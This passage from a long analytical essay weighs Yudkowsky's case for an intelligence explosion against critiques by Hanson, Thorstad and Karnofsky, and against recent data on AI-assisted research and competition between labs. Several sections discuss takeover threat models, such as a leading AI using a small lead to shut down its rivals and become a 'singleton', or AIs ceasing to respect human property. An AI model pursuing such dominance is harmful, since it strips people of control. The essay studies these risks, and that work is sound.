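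These models carry out the first of his three steps for several positions. Tadepalli's simulations also resemble part of the third, since he varies the inputs and measures which matters most. But he uses only one equation, whereas Yudkowsky asked for a range of equations wide enough to include the truth. Ord shows that the choice of equation can change the outcome. If A log(A) replaces A^*r* in the simplest model, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. He concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

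## What evidence did the report give that self-improvement would pay off?

Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement would keep producing gains, using evidence from fossil skulls, the energy that brains use, chess ratings and an online game against Garry Kasparov. None of this evidence came from an AI that rewrote itself, because nobody had built one that improved itself very far. Each argument therefore depends on a further inference from what happened to apes or chess programs to what would happen to such a machine.

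### Human evolution

If every improvement to a mind were much harder to find than the last, the improvements that produced modern people should have come at longer and longer intervals. By Yudkowsky's dates, about 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, and *Homo erectus*, an early human, and another 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. Under sharply diminishing returns, he argued, the later step should have taken something like ten times as long as the earlier one, but it took less time.

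He acknowledged that biologists did not choose those three names to mark equal gains in intelligence, so the intervals prove little. He replied, admittedly without much rigor, that evidence from tools, campfires and throats suited to speech suggests roughly steady or slightly accelerating progress, as does the growth in brain size. He also thought that if returns had fallen sharply, other species would nearly have caught up with humans, just as none of the millions of poisonous species is far ahead of the rest. Chimpanzees, however, are nowhere near as intelligent as people.

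Natural selection may also have favoured intelligence more strongly once early humans competed mainly by outwitting one another. In that case, intelligence could have grown steadily even as improvements became harder to find. Yudkowsky used a standard result from genetics to limit this possibility. A mutation with a reproductive advantage of *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 768 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 7,700 generations. If better brains had brought smaller and smaller advantages, human evolution would almost have stopped.

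This shows that cleverer individuals kept having more children, but it doesn't necessarily show large gains in intelligence. If everyone in a group wants to mate with its cleverest member, a tiny difference in intelligence brings a big reproductive reward. Yudkowsky acknowledged this exception and noted that an AI working on a scientific problem gets no such reward for being slightly better than its neighbours.

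He extended the argument from apes to AI by adding a feedback loop that evolution lacked. Natural selection did not become better at designing brains when *Homo erectus* appeared, whereas an AI could use each improvement to look for the next. He argued that if steady outside pressure was enough to produce steady gains, pressure that grew with every gain should produce runaway gains.

But steady returns don't guarantee anything so dramatic. If an AI's ability rises in proportion to the total effort spent on it, and its daily effort is proportional to its ability, then its ability grows exponentially. It might double every day or every twenty years, and we can't infer the rate from skulls.

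The fossil record also has a selection effect, because anyone studying fossils would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, even if it almost never evolves. Yudkowsky compared this to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred. Hardly anyone finishes, and those who do will typically have spent about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones, so their times don't show which locks were harder. By the same reasoning, any very unlikely steps in evolution should be spread widely over the history of life. He concluded that the few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to plausibly include one.

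### Brain size

Yudkowsky asked why humans evolved a brain that is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20% of the body's energy. He reasoned that if a mutation let a brain do the same thinking on 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, the species should evolve a smaller brain and use the saved energy for its immune system. Human ancestors evolved larger brains instead, so he concluded that better brain design had made additional brain tissue more valuable.

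Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may light so many more rooms that they spend more on lighting than before. Similarly, an improved algorithm could make it worthwhile to run an AI on more computers, which would make the next improvement to the algorithm more valuable.

The argument has to rule out the possibility that hunting or cooking made food easier to get, which would have let early humans support larger brains even if larger brains had not become more useful. It is also weak evidence of how large the gains were. Yudkowsky thought that most of the difference between people and chimpanzees lay in how their brains work, not in their size. He therefore concluded only that human intelligence did not take a hundredfold increase in hardware. This counts against the view that each small gain in intelligence needs exponentially more computing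 power.

Some of his evidence even counts against the claim that self-improvement would pay off. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, and many people have larger-than-average heads that did not endanger their mothers at birth. He inferred that natural selection has not strongly favoured larger brains in recent times. One would expect this if the returns to brain size had started to diminish.

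### From apes to engineers

Yudkowsky thought that if evolution could easily improve intelligence, engineers should find it even easier, because natural selection can't plan ahead. Hardly any living thing has a freely rotating wheel, since half a wheel is no use to an animal, but an engineer can picture the finished wheel and then build it. He inferred that engineers should be able to make progress wherever evolution did.

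To test this, he imagined a future in which people need eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*. He said this would astonish him, because evolution needed hundreds of millions of years for the first stage and less than two million for the second. The chimpanzee brain has most of the human brain's parts, so he expected that anyone who could build those would soon build the rest.

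AI has developed in a different order. Language models learned to write essays and computer programs before anyone had built a robot that could feed itself in a forest as a chimpanzee does. They learned from what people had written, which no ape could do. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in a footnote, saying that engineers might build an AI that matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks by a method unlike evolution's and then get stuck. The short interval between *Homo erectus* and modern people is a poor guide to how quickly such AIs will pass through the human range.

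### Chess programs

Yudkowsky used chess as a case in which people had improved the software and measured the results. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had an Elo rating of around 2,700 and, by his figures, performed 11.8 billion arithmetic operations a second. About a decade later, Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 on an ordinary desktop processor performing 2.4 billion. A player rated 502 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them. Rybka apparently reached its higher rating with a fifth of the computing power, which suggests that an AI could make large gains without waiting for better chips.

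The software had clearly improved a great deal, but these figures can't show by how much. Special-purpose chips did much of Deep Blue's chess calculation, and a count of its general arithmetic leaves them out. Muehlhauser and Salamon had put its speed at 1.5 trillion instructions per second. The figure for Rybka appears to be its processor's clock speed, although the processor had four cores, each able to do several operations per tick. Later in the report, Yudkowsky gives that figure as 2.8 billion. The ratings also come from different opponents, since Deep Blue earned its reputation against people and Rybka played other programs.

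A bigger gap in the argument is that people wrote the chess program Rybka, and playing better chess did not help it write a better chess program. Yudkowsky pointed out that chess also provides evidence that self-improvement would fizzle, since an unchanged program's rating rises by only a fixed amount each time its computing power doubles.

### More minds, faster minds or better minds

In his dispute with Hanson over how an AI would best use its computing power, Yudkowsky ranked having more minds below having larger or faster ones, and those below better-designed ones:

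quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Yudkowsky admitted to "considerable handwaving" in comparing larger brains with more brains, but he gave an example of how poorly many brains can do against a better one. In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against the rest of the world. More than 50,000 people took part at some point, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with advice from young chess stars. They played far better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the other side's online discussions, and added a note that this weakened the evidence substantially.

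He also observed that the number of scientists had grown enormously since 1970, while the world didn't seem to be changing any faster than it had between 1930 and 1970. He blamed this mainly on the way people organise science, and thought a single AI spread over many computers might avoid this. Unlike Kasparov's opponents, the AI could copy a skill from one part of itself to another. But he conceded that scientific problems might have become harder about as fast as the number of scientists grew. If so, this history is evidence that an AI's gains would shrink.

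His case for speed rests on how many steps a computer can take one after another. If people had talked nonstop for 150,000 years, at one sentence every five seconds, they would have spoken about a trillion sentences. A 2013 processor could carry out a hundred times that many steps in a day. But a fast mind would still have to wait for physical processes. Some laboratories in 2013 offered to make a short protein to order in 72 hours. To a mind running a million times as fast as a person's, that would feel like about 8,200 years.

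Yudkowsky suggested a test of whether a field is held back more by a shortage of thinking or of equipment. Most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which means researchers must be scarcer than equipment. But astronomers use every minute they can get on a large telescope. AI research now looks more like astronomy. Companies keep their chips running day and night, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. By Yudkowsky's test, faster thinkers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

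Quality ranked first because of the gap between chimpanzees and people. One could object that this gap came from language and writing, which let each generation build on what the last one learned, and that no species can gain that advantage twice. Yudkowsky answered that people may be only just past the threshold. They still can't pass on a skill without years of teaching, and some never understand linear algebra however well others explain it.

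He was least sure about size, but the language models of the 2020s improved largely because companies trained bigger ones on more data. Size and quality may not be separate choices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a finding that better training methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. A laboratory that stopped building larger models might therefore gain less from better designs.

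### Bottleneck or breakthrough

Yudkowsky expected any self-improving AI either to stop improving or to improve very quickly. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, shows how improvement can stop. Running it on its own code makes it faster, but running it again finds little or nothing new, because the faster compiler still makes only the same improvements. An AI that could think of new kinds of improvement would keep improving. Yudkowsky thought very few AIs would improve themselves slowly and steadily, because one that did would soon become capable enough to go faster.

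He had to guess how capable an AI would need to be to improve itself. Evolution produced human brains without any foresight, so a very unintelligent process can produce intelligence if it makes enough attempts. He cited an estimate of between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms, which is more designs than any computer could test. At the other extreme, he imagined a machine with John von Neumann's ability that ran very fast and explored many ideas at once. If such a machine couldn't design a better AI, people couldn't either.

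His median estimate was that an explosion would take much more than an improved compiler but significantly less than the fast von Neumann. He said this estimate came mostly from ignorance, and he took seriously the possibility that an AI can't contribute much until it is as good at computer science as people are. A mouse, for example, would do no better than chance at redesigning mice. Still, he thought Good required too much by starting from a machine that surpasses people at everything, because an AI could be excellent at computer science and hopeless at charming people.

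The two outcomes he describes, getting stuck or taking off, apply to an AI that works without outside help. By 2026, AIs were writing large amounts of code for the companies that build them, but people still chose the projects and supplied the chips. Such a partnership can speed up gradually, without a single moment when the AI becomes capable enough.

An AI might also improve rapidly and then stall. Tom Cunningham and eight other researchers describe such "growth spurts" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and that AIs can improve only one of them. If they cut the computing power it uses by a factor of a hundred, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. If they cut it by a factor of a million, the total is still slightly more than 50. Progress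 would look explosive for a while and then stop until somebody improved the other process.

### Thorstad's critique

David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the argument about convergent goals, also wrote "Against the Singularity Hypothesis". Harris summarises its reasons for doubting that AI will far surpass human intelligence within months or years. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow component can hold up all the others, and money and physics also set limits. More hardware also brings less than proportional gains. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

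For the claim about ideas, Thorstad relies on economists who found that semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, or between 21 and 22 times over that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. In the calculation where computers do the research on faster computers, progress slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the one before. Diminishing returns of the size recorded for chips would therefore not stop a runaway process if thinking were all it needed.

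Thorstad's point about slow components is harder to answer, because it applies even if ideas stay plentiful. A faster chip designer still has to wait for a factory, and an AI that thinks of a better training method still has to train a model to test it. Yudkowsky expected an AI to avoid such delays by rewriting software or renting existing computers.

Thorstad also objects that evidence from one range of intelligence doesn't show what happens at higher levels. Chalmers had argued that Alan Turing was only somewhat more intelligent than the average person but could design something vastly better, the computer. According to Harris, Thorstad answers that the explosion needs this relation to hold at every level of intelligence, not just at Turing's. The objection applies equally to the path from apes to people. Yudkowsky had already written that he knew of no reason for intelligence to become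 much harder to improve just above the human level. That is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to stop there, but the difficulty could still rise sharply at higher levels.

A commenter on Harris's summary replied by citing work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In their models, growth can keep accelerating even when new ideas become much harder to find, if AIs can do most kinds of work. The AIs earn money to buy more computers, which run more AIs, so the number of researchers can grow faster than the difficulty of the research. Another commenter, defending Thorstad, answered that Thorstad had never called diminishing returns decisive. This commenter said that anyone can overcome them by assuming faster growth, and that Thorstad had asked for a good reason to assume it.

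Thorstad is right about the limits of Yudkowsky's evidence. Apes and chess programs show that returns on better thinking can be high, but they don't show that an AI would surpass people within months. However, people need much less evidence to prepare for an intelligence explosion than to claim that one will happen.

### What researchers have measured since

Later in 2013, Katja Grace, who had helped Yudkowsky with research for the report, published "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains", which collected records of improvement in logic puzzles, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning problems and machine learning. Better algorithms had contributed between 50% and 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through many small improvements. This supports Yudkowsky's view that software matters, but he had expected it to matter more than hardware. Progress also looked fairly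 smooth, with few sudden leaps.

METR, an organisation that measures what AIs can do, tried to find out how much work went into each gain in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, because a record of progress over time doesn't show this. The Decoder reported that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. Each 1% gain had taken people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the full speedup took about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain because it rested on interviews with two contributors and an AI's guesses.

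METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to try to improve a record from March 2026, and they contributed little. The models started from a program that people had already improved many times, so the easy gains were gone. Companies have since released stronger models. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent in research to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. If the comparison is right, a new model might make a burst of improvements and then run out of ones it can make.

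*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and eight co-authors, examines more directly whether the feedback could sustain itself. It multiplies three effects: that of better algorithms on AI capability, that of capability on research, and that of research on algorithms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AIs 0.8% more capable, each 1% gain in capability adds 0.9% to research, and each 1% increase in research improves algorithms by 1.2%. The product is 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.2 ≈ 0.86, so the original 1% gain leads to another of only 0.86%, and the process fades out. It keeps accelerating only if the product is above 1.

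They quantified this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI. By their estimate, acceleration can sustain itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents came out, each point has added around 9%. If these gains compound, a model ten points better makes researchers about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly four times needed to reach the threshold. In terms of the reactor analogy, k was still below 1, but the researchers also found signs that the effect was growing.

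The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment with early-2025 AI tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), called their calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several things that might halt an acceleration, including shortages of data and computing power, but found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

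The companies' own figures look more dramatic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that edit whole files. According to Anthropic's numbers, cited in *RSI Is the New AGI*, its AI, Claude, wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent, and each person was producing eight times as much code by 2026. At OpenAI, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

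These figures show that AI researchers now rely heavily on AI, but not that research has become eight times as fast. If programming takes up 40% of a researcher's week and an AI does all of it instantly, she can work at most 1.67 times as fast. The extra code may also just be a longer way of doing the same tasks, and spending $600 a day doesn't show that researchers are discovering more.

### Protein folding

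Yudkowsky also named predicting the shapes of proteins as a problem that an AI would solve on its way to overwhelming power. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In his explosion scenario, predicting these shapes lets the AI design the parts of its molecular factories. In 2013, some of the best predictions still came from volunteers playing Foldit, an online game.

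DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, largely solved the problem of predicting proteins' shapes in 2020. In a blind test, its program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. People designed it and trained it on the many structures that experimenters had published over about fifty years. It did not redesign itself and could only predict protein shapes.

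Yudkowsky had argued that an AI might solve the problem by thinking harder about data that people had already gathered, without slow experiments of its own, and AlphaFold did roughly that. But he had also written that if this were possible, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter", and nearly six years after AlphaFold, nobody has built the molecular factories. He was imagining a superintelligence that would know what to do with the predictions, and AlphaFold is nothing like one. Somebody still has to work out which proteins would fit together into a factory, make them and find out why the first attempts don't work.

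## Would one project outgrow the rest of the world?

Even if better thinking keeps leading to better thinking, the gains could go to one AI or to thousands. If one AI pulls far ahead, its goals determine what happens to everyone. If many AIs improve together, the outcome depends on how they trade, compete and restrain one another, and one AI with bad goals might do no more damage than one criminal company does now. Yudkowsky expected a single winner. Hanson thought this very unlikely, and they argued about it from 2008 onwards.

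### A company that keeps its tools to itself

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) opens with Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. Better design software, for example, might lead to better chips, which run better design software. UberTool sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements for its own toolmakers. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

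Hanson's nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that his team build computer tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the first mouse most of them had seen, along with video conferencing, email and linked documents. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that traveling to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

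Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to improve. A mouse makes it easier to edit a document but does little to help anyone invent the next mouse. Engelbart's story shows that a team can understand a powerful technology years before everyone else without outgrowing the world, but it is weaker evidence about a tool that does the inventing itself.

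Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Leads tend to be large if each win makes the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. They tend to be small if information leaks, competitors share standards, or firms need supplies from one another. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added that competitors with very different designs would end up further apart. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about which conditions would hold for AI. Hanson noted that life on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any rival form, while farming and industry left far more survivors. He attributed the change mainly to information becoming harder to contain, and took it as a good sign.

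### Countries and apes

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky asks why China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows most should pull further ahead every year. His answer is that China could easily import what others had already discovered. Chimpanzees fell further and further behind humans because the genes that improved human brains never reached them. Whether an AI's rivals can keep up therefore depends partly on whether its improvements can spread to them.

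Yudkowsky describes two extreme cases.

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too varied for AIs to use one another's improvements cheaply | Similar enough for AIs to trade code and learned skills |
| Projects | Few, and they publish little | Very many, and they sell or publish most discoveries |
| Source of progress | One AI's changes to itself, after a basic discovery that nobody else has | The whole economy of AIs and researchers |
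| Large AIs | Stay united as they add hardware | Split into parts with goals of their own |
| Leads | Grow enormously towards the end | Stay small, because those behind catch up cheaply |
| Result | One AI can restrain all the others | A lot of trade and no global coordination |

The conditions in the table's rows need not occur together. For example, if the world had only three AI projects, the leads between them could still be small if their researchers kept changing jobs. Yudkowsky also warned against calling either extreme good or bad.

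He thought that sufficiently large and rapid returns could override the other conditions and produce one winner, however many projects there were and however much they usually shared. If a simple trick gave an AI superintelligence and molecular factories within five seconds, a rival would be very unlikely to find the same trick in that time. The AI would also have no reason to sell the trick, even for a billion dollars, because it could have far more by waiting five seconds.

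Yudkowsky allowed one possible exception, that any very large mind must break up into conflicting parts. He doubted this because the cells of a human brain share the same genes and don't fight one another. But he also said he did not find the five-second trick plausible. If growth is slower, the size of a project's lead matters.

### A lead of seven days

In the local scenario, the nearest competitor starts out only seven days behind. Yudkowsky says a late surge in ability could widen that gap enough for the leader to shut its rivals down or limit their growth. He doesn't calculate this, but his earlier equation for researchers who run on ever faster computers shows how it could happen. Their speed is 1/(*c* − *t*), which becomes infinite at time *c*. If two projects follow this curve a week apart, and the leader is *d* days from infinite speed, the leader is (*d* + 7)/*d* times as fast as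 its rival.

| Days until the leader's curve becomes infinite | Leader's speed compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 700 | 1.01 times |
| 70 | 1.1 times |
| 7 | 2 times |
| 1 | 8 times |
| 0.1 | 71 times |

Physical limits would eventually stop the projects' accelerating growth, but the leader could get very far ahead first, even if its rival never slowed down. The lead would grow only because each doubling took less time than the last. If both projects doubled their ability every month, the leader would stay about 18% ahead. A small lead could also be decisive if it let the leader cross a threshold first, for example by building the first molecular factory.

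But the rival is still only a week behind. If both projects eventually reach the same limit, the rival gets there a week after the leader and the gap closes. To win permanently, the leader has to use that week to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky assumed it could, and called the result a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single power with no serious competitors.

Hanson would also ask how large the leading project was at the start. If it had 1% of the world's resources for AI research, it would have to use them 99 times as productively as everyone else to match their combined output. With 20%, it would need to be only four times as productive. Hanson's criticism was usually about a project that was tiny on a global scale, so it applies less well to a company that already does a large share of the world's AI research.

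### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky still leaned towards a local takeoff in 2013, mainly because he expected the returns to be very large. A lesser reason was how different and incompatible the AI designs of the time were. Hanson had argued that successful methods would drive out most of this variety. Yudkowsky respected that argument, and he saw that open-source chess programs had improved faster because programmers shared their ideas. Both points had shifted him "significantly" towards thinking the global scenario was "not completely unthinkable".

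Hanson was right about the variety of designs, since by the early 2020s nearly all the leading language models used the transformer, which researchers at Google had published in 2017. But developers still can't simply copy a skill from one company's model into another's. They usually have to train their own model on suitable data, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described in the local case.

He did not think a global takeoff would necessarily be good for people. AIs might share every discovery with one another, but a better algorithm for thinking can't easily be installed in a human brain. He compared people to poor countries whose laws keep out foreign investment. Somebody could sneak into North Korea and open a shop, but only a person who cared about North Koreans would choose that over a better investment elsewhere. AIs would likewise have little reason to help people catch up unless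 some of the AIs wanted to.

Even a few Friendly AIs could make a big difference. If one in a million cooperating AIs were Friendly, people might get a millionth of the universe, which Yudkowsky pointed out is a great deal of matter and energy. Someone would still have to work out, before the takeoff began, how to make that AI Friendly.

Hanson thought ordinary institutions might protect people well enough. In a 2017 blog post collected in *Our Future*, he argued that laws that stop software from stealing from other software may also stop it from stealing from people. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he compared the cost of controlling AIs to what managers take from the owners of a company. He thought people could live well on their share of a fast-growing economy even if they lost two or four times as much to AIs as owners now lose to managers.

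This depends on the AIs continuing to recognise people's property. Owners can usually restrain a dishonest manager because courts and police are about as capable as he is. If AIs staffed the courts and police too, people would depend on a legal system they could neither understand nor enforce. Hanson accepted part of this worry, writing that when the world speeds up, those who don't speed up with it face larger risks unless they have faster allies to protect them.

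### Why Hanson was not persuaded

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea of a local explosion. By then Hanson had developed his case in several posts and a book. In January 2013 he revisited the three great accelerations of the past and concluded that all of them came from better ways to share innovations. Early humans could copy one another's behaviour reliably. Farmers could trade seeds and animals over long distances. Networks of specialists then spread better methods of farming and of building machines through journals and meetings. If the next acceleration also comes from sharing, a project that hides its discoveries gives up the main source of growth.

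This explanation also changes what the comparison with apes means. Yudkowsky emphasised genes that chimpanzees could not acquire, while Hanson emphasised culture that people could pass on to one another. But chimpanzees could not acquire that culture either, so the human case still shows that sharing can benefit one group enormously while leaving another behind.

Hanson was puzzled that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, hardly discussed his objection. He wanted to know how a small project could improve software faster than the rest of the world when everyone else was also trying. Feedback would not help the project much if other people's software benefited from it almost as strongly. Secrecy would prevent others from using the project's discoveries, but the project would also lose the money it could earn by selling them. A contributor to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online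 reading group on Bostrom's book, made the related point that a promising project may attract more money and researchers, but it has to grow enormously before its own work matters as much as the rest of the world's.

Hanson based his view partly on his idea of intelligence as skill at many different tasks. He thought a mind gets this skill from thousands of well-made parts, so there is no single place to improve it. In nine years of working in AI, he had never seen the choice of overall design make a huge difference. As an analogy, he imagined someone in the year 1000 who knew only that "industry" was coming and would involve iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and waving it about in the town square to make everyone obey him.

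Language models are evidence against part of this, because a single model with a fairly simple design can translate, write programs and answer medical questions without anyone having built a separate part by hand for each skill. Hanson acknowledged in 2022 that the new systems had simple designs and did well on an impressively wide range of tasks. He argued that this did not make a local explosion more likely, because the systems had done essentially nothing to improve themselves. That reply was reasonable then, but it has weakened as AI companies have begun to use their models for much of their own programming.

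### How large are the lumps?

Hanson considered "lumpiness" the main issue. Progress is lumpy if much of it comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. A team that makes a very large discovery can jump far ahead, but one of a thousand small discoveries would put it only slightly ahead.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was a large lump in AI progress. In 2017, DeepMind's program taught itself the board game Go without using anything people had learned about it, and still played better than the versions trained on human games. He also noted that it had improved quickly without rewriting its own code. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), Hanson replied that one large lump, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often such events happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

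Yudkowsky said on a podcast that he had asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson proposed a test using citations. If AI advances came in unusually large steps, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. Studies had found that citations are distributed among papers in almost the same way in most fields, and Hanson expected recent AI research to fit that pattern.

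The test is better than no test, but citations are an indirect measure. Researchers may cite the best paper of the year about equally often whether it doubles a program's ability or improves it by 5%. Hanson raised this possibility in a later addition to the post, though he thought it unlikely. A commenter pointed out that smooth progress in research can also produce a sudden jump in what the resulting technology can do. Many small advances went into the first atomic bomb, and each left the world's most powerful nuclear explosion at zero, but together they raised it to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT.

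AlphaGo Zero also shows that a large advance can spread beyond the team that made it. DeepMind published the method, and volunteers used it to build Leela Zero, a strong program that anyone could download.

AI Impacts, a research group, reached a view closer to Hanson's. It measures a sudden jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says the group had seen no convincing reason to think large jumps were more likely in AI than in other technologies, where they are very rare, though it still considered the question open. In an interview with the group, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Progress since then makes that estimate look much too late, but he could still be right that many projects will get there together.

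In 2019 Hanson discussed a proposal by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, that general AI could consist of many narrow services from separate firms, such as one that reads medical papers and another that designs experiments. Drexler's critics answered that a single system would usually do better, because training one system on a whole task tends to work better than joining separate parts. Hanson compared these critics to Marx and Engels, who expected a single monopolist to dominate each industry and the monopolists then to merge into a few giant firms. The success of general-purpose language models supports the critics' view, but it doesn't settle the dispute about a local takeoff, because different companies can each control such a model.

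### Leads between AI developers

Hanson noted in 2022 that the best AI systems were not much better than the second- and third-best, and called this weak evidence against a runaway leader. The lead has changed often since. On LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in March 2025, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that their models had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. No company held a lasting lead across the main tests in 2026.

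Open models, which anyone can download and run, have followed some advances within months. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model with similar results in mathematics and programming. On LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, the best open model scored 8% below the best closed model in January 2024 and only 1.7% below it in February 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. Votes on everyday questions may hide larger differences on difficult work, and open models still trailed the best closed ones in autumn 2026.

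Companies share much less about how they build their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used, citing competition and safety. It also hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from copying it. DeepSeek, however, published R1 and described how it trained the model. So the industry doesn't match either of Yudkowsky's extremes. Its few leading developers keep many secrets, but they build similar models and sell access to them, which UberTool would never have done.

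Overall, this record looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. But it comes from a period when people still directed the research, and a lead that seems small at that pace might not stay small at a faster one. If ability doubles once a year, a developer four months behind has about 79% of the leader's ability. If it doubles every month, the same developer has about 6%. The follower might do better if it could use the leader's AI for its own research, so much depends on whether the leader keeps selling access.

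Public rankings also omit unreleased models. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not plan to release a model as capable as its Olympiad one for many months. Companies currently have a strong reason to release their best models, because customers pay for them. But if a model became more valuable for designing its successor than for selling to customers, its owner might earn more by keeping it private, and competitors might not discover how far behind they were until much later.

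## Did the restated argument show that the Institute's own work would help?

Someone could accept all five theses and still see no reason to donate to the Institute, which also had to show that its own work would reduce the risk. In his May 2012 critique, Karnofsky called reducing threats to human survival a fairly promising cause and planned to investigate it further, but he advised donors against giving to the Institute. He thought its research would probably increase the danger if it had any effect at all.

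### A chain of assumptions

In his third objection, Karnofsky argued that the Institute's research would matter only if the future followed a very specific course. He expected specialised programs to keep overtaking people in one field after another, and doubted there would be a sudden jump to a machine that outdid people at everything. By the time general AI was close, these programs might have changed the world so much that a theory written in 2012 would be useless. He had told Tallinn that some of the Institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet.

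He also thought that programmers might not be able to separate intelligence from friendliness. As far as he knew, IBM's programmers judged Watson's intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. A team that works this way builds in some of what people want without a separate theory of friendliness. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

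He didn't give a probability for each assumption, but invented figures show how the objection works.

| What has to happen | Chance, given the rows above | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| General AI arrives this century | 80% | 80% |
| It comes as a jump, before narrower AIs transform the field | 40% | 32% |
| Its makers design its goals separately from its abilities | 50% | 16% |
| The Institute finishes a correct theory in time | 10% | 1.6% |
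| The makers use the theory | 30% | 0.5% |

None of these figures is absurdly low, but together they give only about a one in 200 chance that the theory would be used. The danger could still be large, because the last two rows concern the Institute, not the AI. If an AI that met the conditions in the first three rows without a correct theory caused a catastrophe nine times out of ten, the chance of such a catastrophe would be about 14%.

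### Several routes to the same result

Muehlhauser answered in July 2012, in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, that the case for worrying about AI had far fewer necessary steps than it seemed. Many people thought it depended on a hard takeoff, and he admitted that the Institute's name and Yudkowsky's writings encouraged this. He offered a version that did not:

1. Machines will eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them so easily.
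2. They won't necessarily do what people want.
3. Research and other preparations can make it more likely that they will.
4. People should start now, because the research may take a long time and AI may not be far off.

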